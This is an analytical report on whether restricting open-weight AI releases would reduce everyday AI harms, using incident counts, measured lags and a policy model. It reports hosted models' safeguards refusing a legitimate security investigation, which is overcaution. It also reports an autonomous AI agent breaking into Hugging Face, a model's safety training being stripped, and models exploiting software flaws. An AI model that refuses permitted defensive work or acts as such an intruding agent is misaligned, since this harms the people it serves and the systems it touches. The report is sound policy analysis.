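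The harm from wrongful facial-recognition matches depends more on how police use them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system wrongly matches one photograph in a million, and that police search ten million driving-licence photographs for a thief's face. On average, the search will return ten innocent people who look like the thief. If the thief has no licence, every match will be innocent. Whether any of them goes to jail depends on what the police do next. If a witness picks one of them from a line-up, that adds little evidence, because the software selected that person for resembling the thief.

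*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists two American cases of this kind that were recently added to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. A woman in Maryland was arrested in 2021 and a commercial crabber in Florida in 2024, each allegedly after a false lead from facial recognition. Police are authorised users of such systems. Requiring officers to have independent evidence before an arrest would help, and so would a more accurate system, but neither depends on who holds the model's weights.

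### Chatbots, privacy and jobs

In the recorded cases, harm to chatbot users mostly involves hosted models. Atherton's list for May to July 2026 has a group of 11 incidents in which chatbots or AI-generated material allegedly contributed to delusions, self-harm or violence, or exposed a child to disturbing content. At least nine of the 11 involve a service that its developer hosts, and eight of those nine concern ChatGPT or GPT-4o. Several are cases of misuse, since the user was allegedly planning an attack. In the others, a lonely or unwell person was using a popular product in an ordinary way, and it allegedly made things worse.

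These figures, like those for fraud and hacking, probably exaggerate the role of hosted models. A family can ask OpenAI for the records of a relative's conversations, but if the relative used a downloaded model, there may be no records to find and no company to sue. Some companion apps also run on open-weight models. A host can correct or withdraw a model that encourages delusions, but if the model is open-weight, an app's operator can keep using an old copy. Controls on spread would therefore help a little here, if hosts did correct their models.

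Loss of privacy is similar. In September 2026 the New York hospital Weill Cornell Medicine learned that a radiology study had used patients' information in AI tools without authorisation, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused the information. In India, engineers at a contractor allegedly processed school students' data with Google's Gemini, a hosted model that had never left Google's servers. In both cases the people who held the data were careless with it. Spread does matter when a model has memorised personal details from its training data. A host can block questions that draw those details out, but anyone can keep asking them once the weights are public.

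Of these harms, job loss is the one that controls on spread are least likely to reduce. An employer who wants to replace a team of translators can do it with a subscription to a hosted model. The only obvious way controls could help is by making automation more expensive. If free models keep its cost down, controls could slow job loss slightly, but only until hosted models became cheap. In one of the employment cases on Atherton's list, Meta allegedly used an AI-assisted process for layoffs that picked a disproportionate number of employees on protected leave. Meta is itself a leading AI developer, so it would have had capable models under any controls.

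### What lists of risks count

Controls on spread would thus leave several kinds of harm almost untouched. It is harder to say whether these are the larger part, because there is no common unit for a lost job, a wrongful arrest and an emptied bank account. People who want to test whether controls would reduce most other harms have to rely on counts of the risks experts have named or of reported incidents.

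*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, since enlarged) is the largest count of the first kind. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and sorts those described clearly enough into seven domains.

| Domain | Share of listed risks | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 78% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
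| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 73% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 13% | 67% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 52% |
| Misinformation | 5% | 47% |

On this count, misuse is about a sixth of the total. That understates what controls on spread could affect, because other domains also contain relevant risks. A generous count would add attacks on AI systems (7%), AI that pursues its own goals (7%), AI with dangerous capabilities (5%) and exposure to toxic content (8%), which includes child sexual abuse material. Together with misuse, these make up 43%, so controls that eliminated all of them would still leave more than half of the total.

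Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by intent, classing 35% as intentional, 35% as unintentional and the rest as unclear. They count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whoever is pursuing it, so the intentional share covers more than misuse. For example, an employer who automates a department intends to cut jobs, and 35% of the risks under inequality and declining job quality are classed as intentional. So are 52% of the risks from AI with goals of its own, where the intention is mostly the AI's. By contrast, 78% of the risks under unfair discrimination are unintentional, so keeping tools from people with bad intentions would do little to reduce them.

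These percentages are a poor guide to the amount of harm. An entry about profanity counts as much as one about a pandemic, and a risk that many documents discuss is counted many times. The authors acknowledge that they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are. The repository is better evidence of the range of harms that worry people who write about AI, and most of those kinds of harm do not start with a stranger getting hold of a model.

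### What incident databases count

Incident databases record events that have happened or nearly happened. The highest incident number in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. The OECD's monitor, which draws on news articles and also includes hazards that have not yet caused harm, listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards in early October. The tenfold difference suggests that the totals depend heavily on what the compilers choose to count.

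Misuse is much more prominent in these databases than in the repository. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the repository, uses language models to classify the incidents reported in the AI Incident Database, and they label about half as intentional. The largest domain is malicious actors, and the vast majority of its incidents fall under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, a category that also includes humiliating or sexual images. TechRound reported a separate count of the database's 346 incidents for 2025, in which deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) were the most common type.

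Atherton's groupings for May to July 2026 allow a rough check. Of the 148 incidents added to the database in those months, 27 concern scams and impersonation, 25 political influence and 12 sexual images, for a total of 64, or 43%. Adding all 11 incidents of hacking and misbehaving AI agents, and all 12 in which people faked images or voices for other reasons, brings the total to 87, or 59%, although some of those were accidents. The other 61 include invented citations in court filings, crashes by driverless cars and the chatbot cases. Only eight fall under public institutions and civil rights, and five under employment, pricing and profiling.

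Atherton warns against reading the groups as measures of frequency, so those proportions don't show that misuse is most of the harm AI does and discrimination a small part. Of the 25 incidents in the political group, 14 come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, because he searched back through the local press while looking into fakes around an election there. A similar search of employment tribunals might have made discrimination the largest group.

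The database also counts every entry equally, however many people were affected. Two of the 148 entries concern Florida families whose dogs had gone missing. Scammers sent each family an AI-generated picture of its dog and asked for money for a vet. Eightfold, a company whose hiring tools allegedly scored job applicants in secret for many employers, has only one entry. Counting this way can also understate ordinary-use harm, since a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly cheated more than 20,000 people is a single entry.

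The database will also tend to miss harms that victims cannot see, because it depends on media reports and voluntary submissions. A deepfake of a politician is public and journalists can show it, but a rejected job applicant gets a form letter and usually doesn't know whether software scored the application. In Mobley v. Workday, the two sides still disagree after three years of litigation about which of 15,000 people the software assessed.

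Trends in incident reports are hard to interpret for the same reason. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, generators of images, voices and video now account for around half of all reports, up sharply since 2022. Fraud with these tools has surely grown, but so has the number of journalists looking for it. The OECD also finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI.

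Weighting incidents by severity would be an improvement if people could agree on severity. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was very small and some of the reports were incomplete, but anyone who claims to know what share of the total harm each kind makes up is still going well beyond the data.

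### A worked example

The weights, then, are largely a matter of judgement, but simple arithmetic can still show what the coverage claim would need. Let coverage be the fraction of all harm that controls on spread would remove:

coverage = sum over all harms of (weight of the harm × fraction of it removed)

Every input below is invented. Suppose the controls would remove 60% of catastrophic misuse, such as an engineered pandemic, and 30% of everyday misuse, such as fraud and fake sexual images. Suppose they would also remove 5% of the combined harm to chatbot users and to privacy, and none of the discrimination or job loss. The table applies three sets of weights, where a harm's weight is its share of the total harm.

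| Harm | Fraction removed | Equal weights | Catastrophe dominates | Catastrophic misuse left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | 60% | 20% | 90% | – |
| Everyday misuse | 30% | 20% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Chatbot and privacy harm | 5% | 20% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Discrimination | 0% | 20% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Job loss | 0% | 20% | 2.5% | 25% |
| **Coverage** | | **19%** | **about 55%** | **about 9%** |

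With equal weights, the controls remove about a fifth of the harm. Somebody who thinks a pandemic would dwarf everything else might give catastrophic misuse 90% of the weight, which raises coverage to about 55%, or most of the harm. But 54 of those 55 percentage points come from catastrophic misuse itself, and the coverage claim is about the *other* harms. Advocates present reducing those as a further benefit for people who doubt the danger of catastrophe. When catastrophic misuse is excluded, coverage drops to about 9%.

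The claim fails however these four harms are weighted. The controls remove at most 30% of any one of them, so they cannot remove more than 30% of the total. If everyday misuse makes up half of the other harm, roughly as the incident databases suggest, and the remaining three share the other half equally, the controls remove about 16% of the total.

The fractions would also have to change a lot. Even if the controls removed 80% of everyday misuse, that misuse would have to make up about 62% of the other harm for coverage to reach half. Given the evidence on substitutes, 80% looks far too high, since fraudsters and propagandists can manage with older or hosted models. Atherton's 148 incidents give a rough ceiling of 24%. That figure assumes that controls could have prevented all 35 incidents involving sexual images, hacking, AI agents or other fakes, but none of the scams or influence campaigns.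 It also assumes, very generously, that nobody would have used a hosted model instead.

The zeros in the table may be wrong too. Hosting might reduce discrimination slightly, because a host can correct a biased model for all its users. Setting both zeros to 5% raises the last result from about 9% to about 11%. The controls could also make some harms worse, which would make their fractions negative and reduce coverage.

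An advocate might mean only that most kinds of harm would fall at least a little. This weaker claim is easier to defend. If both fractions were 5%, all four of the other harms would fall, making it true. But it would also be true of many other policies, such as a modest tax on computing, and a campaigner against biased hiring tools would learn almost nothing from it about whether to support the controls.

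Or the advocate may have a broader policy in mind, such as requiring a test for discrimination as a condition of a licence to release a model. This would help only with harms that show up in a test of the model, so it would have missed the penalties in the Dutch case. The test itself would be responsible for any reduction in harm, and a government could require the same test of a hiring tool that runs on the vendor's own servers, whether or not it did anything to stop models from spreading.

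## Whom would restrictions delay, and for how long?

Keeping a model's weights private usually only delays the spread of its capabilities, because other developers catch up and some of them publish their weights. The value of the delay depends on who has to wait. A state intelligence service might have an equivalent model within weeks, while a hospital's security team or a teenager with a laptop might wait a year.

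### How far open models trail hosted ones

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones by finding a hosted model that performs about as well as a given open-weight model and counting the time between the two. The most thorough work is on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates the lag at four to seven months. The institute's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

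AISI gave the models 70 short exercises, from beginner to expert level, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model released four months earlier. The models also attacked a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on the network as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks, so the true lag may be nearer four months than seven. Waiting also saves money, since one run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model and $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices.

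Several other estimates exist. Lee and Barry assessed GLM-5.2's successor for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Their colleagues Edwards and Emberson looked at general ability in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), as did Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

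| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | General | Several | about 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

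The October figure may be larger because of the date from which Epoch AI counted, rather than because the gap in hacking has widened again. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the same result in late October as a match with the top hosted models of "6-7 months ago". The weights of GLM-5.3 were due at the end of August, so counting from their release makes the lag about two months shorter and puts it within AISI's range. Raschka gives both kinds of figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model.

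All these estimates of the lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so an estimate of four months would become nearly eight. The essay says some of the difference may come from companies running the open models badly.

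### Kimi K3

The lag between hosted and open releases is only part of the wait, because a person also has to be able to run the model. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access on 16 July 2026, and published the weights on 27 July. By Raschka's measure, K3 was then 95 days behind the best hosted models. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3*, the Moonshot AI page that accompanies them. Even at half a byte each, they would fill about 1,400 gigabytes of memory.

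Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators (chips built for AI). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) observes that for anyone without such equipment, being able to download a model is still far from being able to use it. By contrast, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes.

A state or a large company can meet Moonshot's recommendation. A criminal with money could rent the chips or pay a firm that hosts K3, though that firm could monitor its customers. Someone working alone at home has to wait for a smaller model of similar ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. For a home user, the delay may therefore be closer to a year than to four months.

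K3's abilities were also uneven. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its American counterpart, used the same simulated network. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a test based on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the most capable models managed for 20 flaws on average. The American models had their safeguards switched off for these tests, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them.

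A model three months behind in general ability can be much further behind in the skill that worries people most. To estimate how long withholding a model would delay an attack, a government needs to know the lag in that skill for attackers with a given amount of hardware.

### Weights already in circulation

Nobody can recall weights that are already public, so new controls would have no effect at first and would matter more as hosted models improved. If every developer in the world had stopped publishing weights on 3 December 2026, anyone with enough hardware could still have used Kimi K3.1 Pro, which on Raschka's index equals the best hosted model of three months earlier. After a year, the best public model would be about 15 months behind the best hosted one, instead of three or four.

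That gap would matter only for harms that need the newer models, which rules out most written fraud.

Controls in only one country would do less. The best American open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind, about three months more than the leading Chinese model. If the United States alone had banned open publication, the best freely available model would have been the same. The ban would have mattered mostly to users who avoid Chinese models, and those probably include more banks and government agencies than criminals.

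### Commey's model

Commey offers a mathematical model of whom restrictions would delay. In it, a laboratory has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and an imaginary planner wants to release it in the way that is best for society. The release affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries misuse a tool if it is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who protect software and networks.

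The planner chooses among four policies:

- Controlled access: the laboratory hosts the model or admits only approved users.
- Defender-first release: selected defenders get the model early, and the public gets the weights after a set period.
- Safeguarded open weights: the laboratory publishes the weights at once, with default safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- Minimally restricted open weights: the laboratory publishes them at once with few safeguards.

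Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait for a substitute that is good enough for their purpose. Commey assumes that the waiting times are exponential, so a group that still has no substitute is as likely to get one next month as it was in the first month. Substitutes arrive at a rate λ, and the average wait is 1/λ. At Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 a year for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

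Defenders may well wait longer than attackers in practice. Most will not steal weights or buy access from a middleman, and a host's safeguards may block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when investigating an intrusion in July 2026.

If a group has several routes to a substitute, its total rate is the sum of the rates for each route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that theft contributes 0.20 to the adversaries' annual rate of 0.95, distillation 0.30 and other developers' open releases 0.45. Perfect security against theft would reduce the total to 0.75 and lengthen the average wait from just under 13 months to 16. So closing one route completely may still delay the group by only a few months.

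Commey's Proposition 1 compares how much use of the capability the two groups get while the laboratory restricts it. Access in later years counts for less, at a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year. A group that gets a substitute at time T and keeps it has a discounted access of e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging this over all the possible waiting times gives:

discounted access = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

Access comes to 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09, for adversaries and 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90, for defenders. A group that had the model from the first day would have 1/0.35, or about 2.86. Restriction therefore reduces adversaries' possible access by about 27% and defenders' by about 33%.

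When adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction leaves adversaries with more access than defenders have. The laboratory could still be right not to publish the model if an attacker with it does far more damage than a defender with it prevents. In that case, delaying attackers by 13 months could be worth delaying defenders by 17.

Proposition 2 asks what an immediate release would add to each group's capability by a particular date. By time t, a group with rate λ has a probability of e^(−λt) of still lacking a substitute. If the model's usefulness to the group is q, then:

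capability added by release = q × e^(−λt)

At the baseline, q is 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. After one year, release has added about 0.43 to adversaries and 0.47 to defenders. But with the same inputs, release adds more to adversaries at any point in roughly the first seven months, because the model is more useful to them and few of them have found a substitute yet. An analyst could therefore defend either policy by choosing the date.

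Which group gains more can also depend on how quickly each finds substitutes. In one of Commey's counterexamples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at 0.2. A year after release, adversaries have gained 3.7 times as much as defenders. This might apply to a capability that security companies can easily buy from a host that screens its customers.

The baseline rates are illustrative, and the adversaries' rate looks low given the measured lags. An adversary who could use a comparable open model as soon as it appeared would wait perhaps five months on average, a rate of 2.4 per year. Release would then have added only about 0.10 to that adversary's capability after a year. But well-equipped defenders would get the same open model on the same day. Commey's model can't represent this because it treats the waiting times as independent, a limitation noted in the paper. If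 most substitutes come from open releases by other developers, the difference between adversaries and defenders could be much smaller than the difference in their rates suggests, and how soon each group can run the new model would matter more.

### Casual attackers

In Commey's model, restrictions delay opportunistic attackers most. These attackers do not steal weights or run distillation campaigns. If the rate λ at which they find substitutes is close to zero, e^(−λt) stays close to one, and a release gives them nearly its full usefulness even in the long run. States and organised criminals have other ways to get the capabilities, and a state that already has an equivalent loses nothing from a restriction.

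Controls cause the longest delays for people who commit fraud, make fake sexual images and break into poorly protected accounts, and some of the shortest for those most capable of causing a catastrophe. The controls could therefore do more against everyday misuse than against hostile states, which supports the coverage claim.

However, the argument holds only if casual attackers don't already have an adequate model. Commey defines a substitute relative to the task, and for many everyday tasks an older open model is already good enough. Restrictions would not delay attackers on those tasks, and a new release adds nothing for them. These tasks very likely include written fraud, propaganda and most fake still images.

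When a model has a new capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without expert help, older models are not substitutes, so its release gives users the whole capability. Realistic video was such a capability until 2025, but restricting video models now would affect only the improvement from one model to the next.

Even for new capabilities, the casual attacker's rate would stay near zero only if almost no capable developer published. Otherwise, another developer's open model would arrive within months, and a version that runs at home within about a year. If the average wait were one year, the rate would be 1 per year, and the gain from an immediate release would fall to 37% after one year and 14% after two. Controls in a few countries might therefore delay casual attackers for about a year, and only in kinds of misuse that existing models cannot support. That delay is worth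 having, but its benefit is much smaller than it would be at the model's near-zero rate. Commey lists the harm from attackers who need an easy public release among six quantities that nobody has yet measured.

### When release beats control

Proposition 3 gives the point at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes so quickly that an open release becomes better than controlled access. It uses a simplified version of the model, in which harm rises in direct proportion to capability. The result depends on a ratio, θ. Its numerator is the advantage of control over release if these adversaries never found a substitute. Its denominator is the harm that they would do with access from the first day, discounted over time. The threshold rate is:

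λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

Release is better than control only above this threshold rate. With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better if adversaries wait less than about 2.9 years on average. With θ at 0.9, the threshold is 3.15, and release is better only if the average wait is less than about four months. If θ is 1 or more, which can happen when casual misuse or irreversible losses are severe, control is better however short the wait. If θ is zero or less, release is better even against adversaries who have no other route.

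The measured lags average four to seven months, which correspond to rates of about 3.0 and 1.7 per year. At those rates, control is better only if θ is above roughly 0.90 or 0.83, respectively. It is hard to justify a θ that high on the basis of sophisticated adversaries alone, because release also leads to better-equipped defenders and more legitimate use, both of which lower θ. Supporters of control would have to show that release causes large losses of other kinds, either through casual misuse or because published weights stay public permanently.

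Commey warns that a particular adversary may wait a shorter or longer time than the lag between releases, because it may steal the weights earlier or lack the hardware to use an open model when it is released. The calculation shows only how hard control becomes to justify if substitutes arrive at close to the recent pace.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also delay everyone except selected defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave vetted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated software attacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, the same Anthropic team reported that an open model, GLM-5.3, had similar abilities. Anthropic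 has an interest in making its own restraint look useful and a rival's model look dangerous, but the timing agrees with the independent estimates of the lag.

Z.AI gave defenders a much shorter head start with GLM-5.3 itself. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company withheld the weights for two weeks while letting selected security partners use the model.

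In Commey's Proposition 5, a head start succeeds only if defenders have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the planned public release. If μ is the rate at which selected defenders finish this work, and τ is the length of the head start in years, then:

chance of success = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is again the adversaries' rate. The first factor is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit, and the second allows for the limit. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, an average of about five months to put protection in place. With the adversaries' rate at 0.95, the chances are:

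| Length of head start | Chance that protection is in place in time |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% |
| Five months | 55% |
| One year | 70% |
| No limit | 72% |

Two weeks is very little time on these assumptions, and nearly all the benefit comes within the first year. Defenders' speed can matter far more than the length of the head start. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, so a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would hardly do better.

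The 10,000 vulnerabilities are weak evidence of protection, because a defender still has to fix each flaw and get users to install the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports using GLM-5.3 to turn public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can alert attackers to the flaw before most users are protected. Commey's formula omits this risk, leaks from the selected defenders, and fixes that do not work, so the percentages above are probably too high for the inputs assumed.

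### Which policy wins

Commey compares all four policies by adding up the benefits and harms of each over time, including legitimate use, casual misuse and a one-time penalty for publishing weights that nobody can recall. At the baseline, the best choice is a defender-first release with a head start of 1.72 years. Commey advises against reading that length as a recommendation, since the model allowed at most two years. Most of the last few months of the head start don't affect the race between defenders and adversaries, but they improve the total by postponing casual misuse and the penalty for irreversible release.

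Commey then varied thirteen inputs within chosen ranges, producing 2,048 sets of values, and recorded the best policy for each set.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of 2,048 sets in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

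The welfare figures are in arbitrary units, so only the differences between them are meaningful. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the mechanisms interact and did not estimate them from data, so the shares are not probabilities. For example, the 18.3% share for controlled access does not mean it has an 18.3% chance of being the best policy. Many of the wins are also narrow. Defender-first release came out best in 642 sets, but by less than 0.01 in 118 of them.

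The shares depend heavily on the ranges chosen. When Commey narrowed every range, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of the sets and minimally restricted weights in 0.5%. When he widened them, controlled access was best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%, and minimally restricted weights were best in 10.6%. Someone who preferred either control or openness could probably find defensible ranges that favoured it.

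In the model, the case for controlled access depends more on the amount of casual misuse, by ordinary scammers and amateur hackers, than on the speed of sophisticated adversaries such as foreign intelligence services. Controlled access wins 2.5% of the sets in the quarter of the range with the least casual misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Its share falls from 25.3% in the quarter where sophisticated adversaries are slowest to 12.9% in the quarter where they are fastest.

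But Commey's baseline assumes that controlled access eliminates 96% of the casual misuse that would follow a minimally restricted release. That is plausible only if the figure excludes everything casual attackers can already do with older open models. If three quarters of the baseline misuse would happen anyway, that part is the same under every policy and drops out of the comparison. The lead of safeguarded open weights over controlled access would then grow from about 0.35 to about 0.80, making control harder to justify.

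A higher cost of irreversibility instead favors controlled access. Commey sets this cost at 0.38 for safeguarded open weights, in the same arbitrary units, and leaves users of the model to supply their own estimate of a catastrophe's harm to society. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, controlled access overtakes safeguarded weights once the cost of irreversibility passes about 0.73, and overtakes defender-first release at roughly three times the baseline figure. The main set of ranges stops at 0.65 and the widest at 0.90. Anyone who thinks a published AI model could help kill millions of people would choose a far higher number, and controlled access would then rank first in Commey's model almost regardless of how quickly adversaries find substitutes.

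## What harms could the restrictions themselves cause?

Commey's comparison of release policies includes a one-time harm from publishing weights, which nobody can take back, but sets the equivalent harm from controlled access at zero. He acknowledges that controlled access can also cause lasting losses, for example if politicians capture the provider or a service everyone relies on fails. Such harms could cancel some of the benefits of controlling spread, and a few would add to the everyday harms that these controls should reduce if the coverage claim is true.

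### Power in fewer hands

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, raised an early version of this worry in response to that year's licensing proposals. His premise is that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that is useless to blackmailers. A regulator who insisted on safety would have to keep the weights from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The company's staff would still have the full model and could retrain it, study its inner workings and use it to build a successor faster than outsiders could. Howard thinks the licensing board that decided who else might compete could become the most powerful group in the world.

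Events in 2026 have made the worry about government control more concrete. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a June export order that led Anthropic to disable two of its models for all customers worldwide. The Commerce Department had told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use them, even inside the United States, and Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official disputed part of this account and said that the White House does not approve companies' releases.

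These cases involve hosted models and happened without a general ban on open weights. Anthropic's customers could at least switch to a downloadable model a few months behind, so a ban would have left them worse off.

Advocates of controls can reply that AI is concentrated in a few firms mainly because training is expensive, and that open release does little to change this. Few people have 64 accelerators on which to run Kimi K3, so most of its users will depend on a company that hosts it. Controls that covered only the most dangerous abilities would also leave firms free to compete in everything else. This is a fairly strong defence of narrow controls, but a weak defence of requiring a licence for every capable model.

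Both sides have commercial interests. In July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies warned in an open letter that "premature restrictions" on open weights would undermine competition and drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run such models. OpenAI, which supported licences in 2023, would have faced fewer competitors under them.

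### Outside audits and research

Outside researchers can test a hosted model for some kinds of bias without its weights, for example by submitting the same job application under different names and comparing the scores. But *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that filters on top of a hosted model can give a misleading picture of how the model itself performs. The host may also change the model between tests. A downloaded copy stays the same, so a second researcher can repeat the first one's work.

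Other research is impossible without the weights, including the experiment that undid Llama 2's safety training for under $200 and most work on what happens inside a model. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research needs.

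Open weights are less useful for finding discrimination in systems that institutions already use. Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' medical records, and the plaintiffs suing Workday need to know which applicants its software assessed. Publishing a language model's weights would provide neither. Campaigners against bias would still lose something from controls on spread, but a legal right to see how a system treated people would probably help them more than open weights do.

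Developers could limit the loss by giving the weights to vetted researchers, an arrangement described in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA. Meta did roughly this with LLaMA before the weights leaked. Letting researchers run their experiments on the developer's machines would be safer, though the developer could then see what they were looking for and might end their access.

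Many researchers already can't afford to run the largest open models. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that the chips needed to run the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 would cost at least $200,000. Restricting only the largest models would therefore interrupt less university research than one might expect from the number of published models.

### Privacy and local control

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to anyone. NTIA names health care and finance as industries where this can be important. Solaiman and colleagues add that users who run a model themselves can adapt it freely and do not depend on an outside company for continued access. Anthropic's customers did not have this protection against losing access in June.

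But a model that gives a hospital privacy gives a fraudster the same privacy, because nobody can monitor how either uses it. A host could offer the hospital a separate server and a contract that forbids the host from keeping the hospital's records. This would restore much of the hospital's privacy, but the hospital would still depend on the host, which could withdraw the service.

How much privacy people would lose depends on which models the controls cover. Controls on only the largest models would have little effect on clinics, because few could run such models on their own equipment, and an older or smaller model may be good enough for summarising a doctor's notes. But controls broad enough to reduce sexual imagery would also cover the models that a small clinic or a private person can run. Broader controls would therefore prevent more everyday misuse but do more damage to privacy.

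### Defenders locked out: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing AI models, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its internal systems. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the break-in. Its security team then had to examine a log of more than 17,000 actions to establish the order of events, find out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

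According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the attack log to leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which kept the attack data and the credentials in the log inside the company. With the model's help, they finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. They removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing credentials and found no sign of tampering with the publicly downloadable models.

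People drew different lessons from the episode. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Fortune, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, concluded that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's own disclosure is more cautious. It advises defenders to have their own capable model ready before an attack, and states that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

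The case is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct legitimate defence at a bad moment. It is weaker evidence against controls on the spread of AI capabilities, because the obstacle was a filter on a hosted service. A provider could avoid this by checking defenders' identities in advance and giving them a less restricted version, as some developers already do for selected organisations. GLM-5.2 would also remain available under new controls, though it will become less useful against newer attackers.

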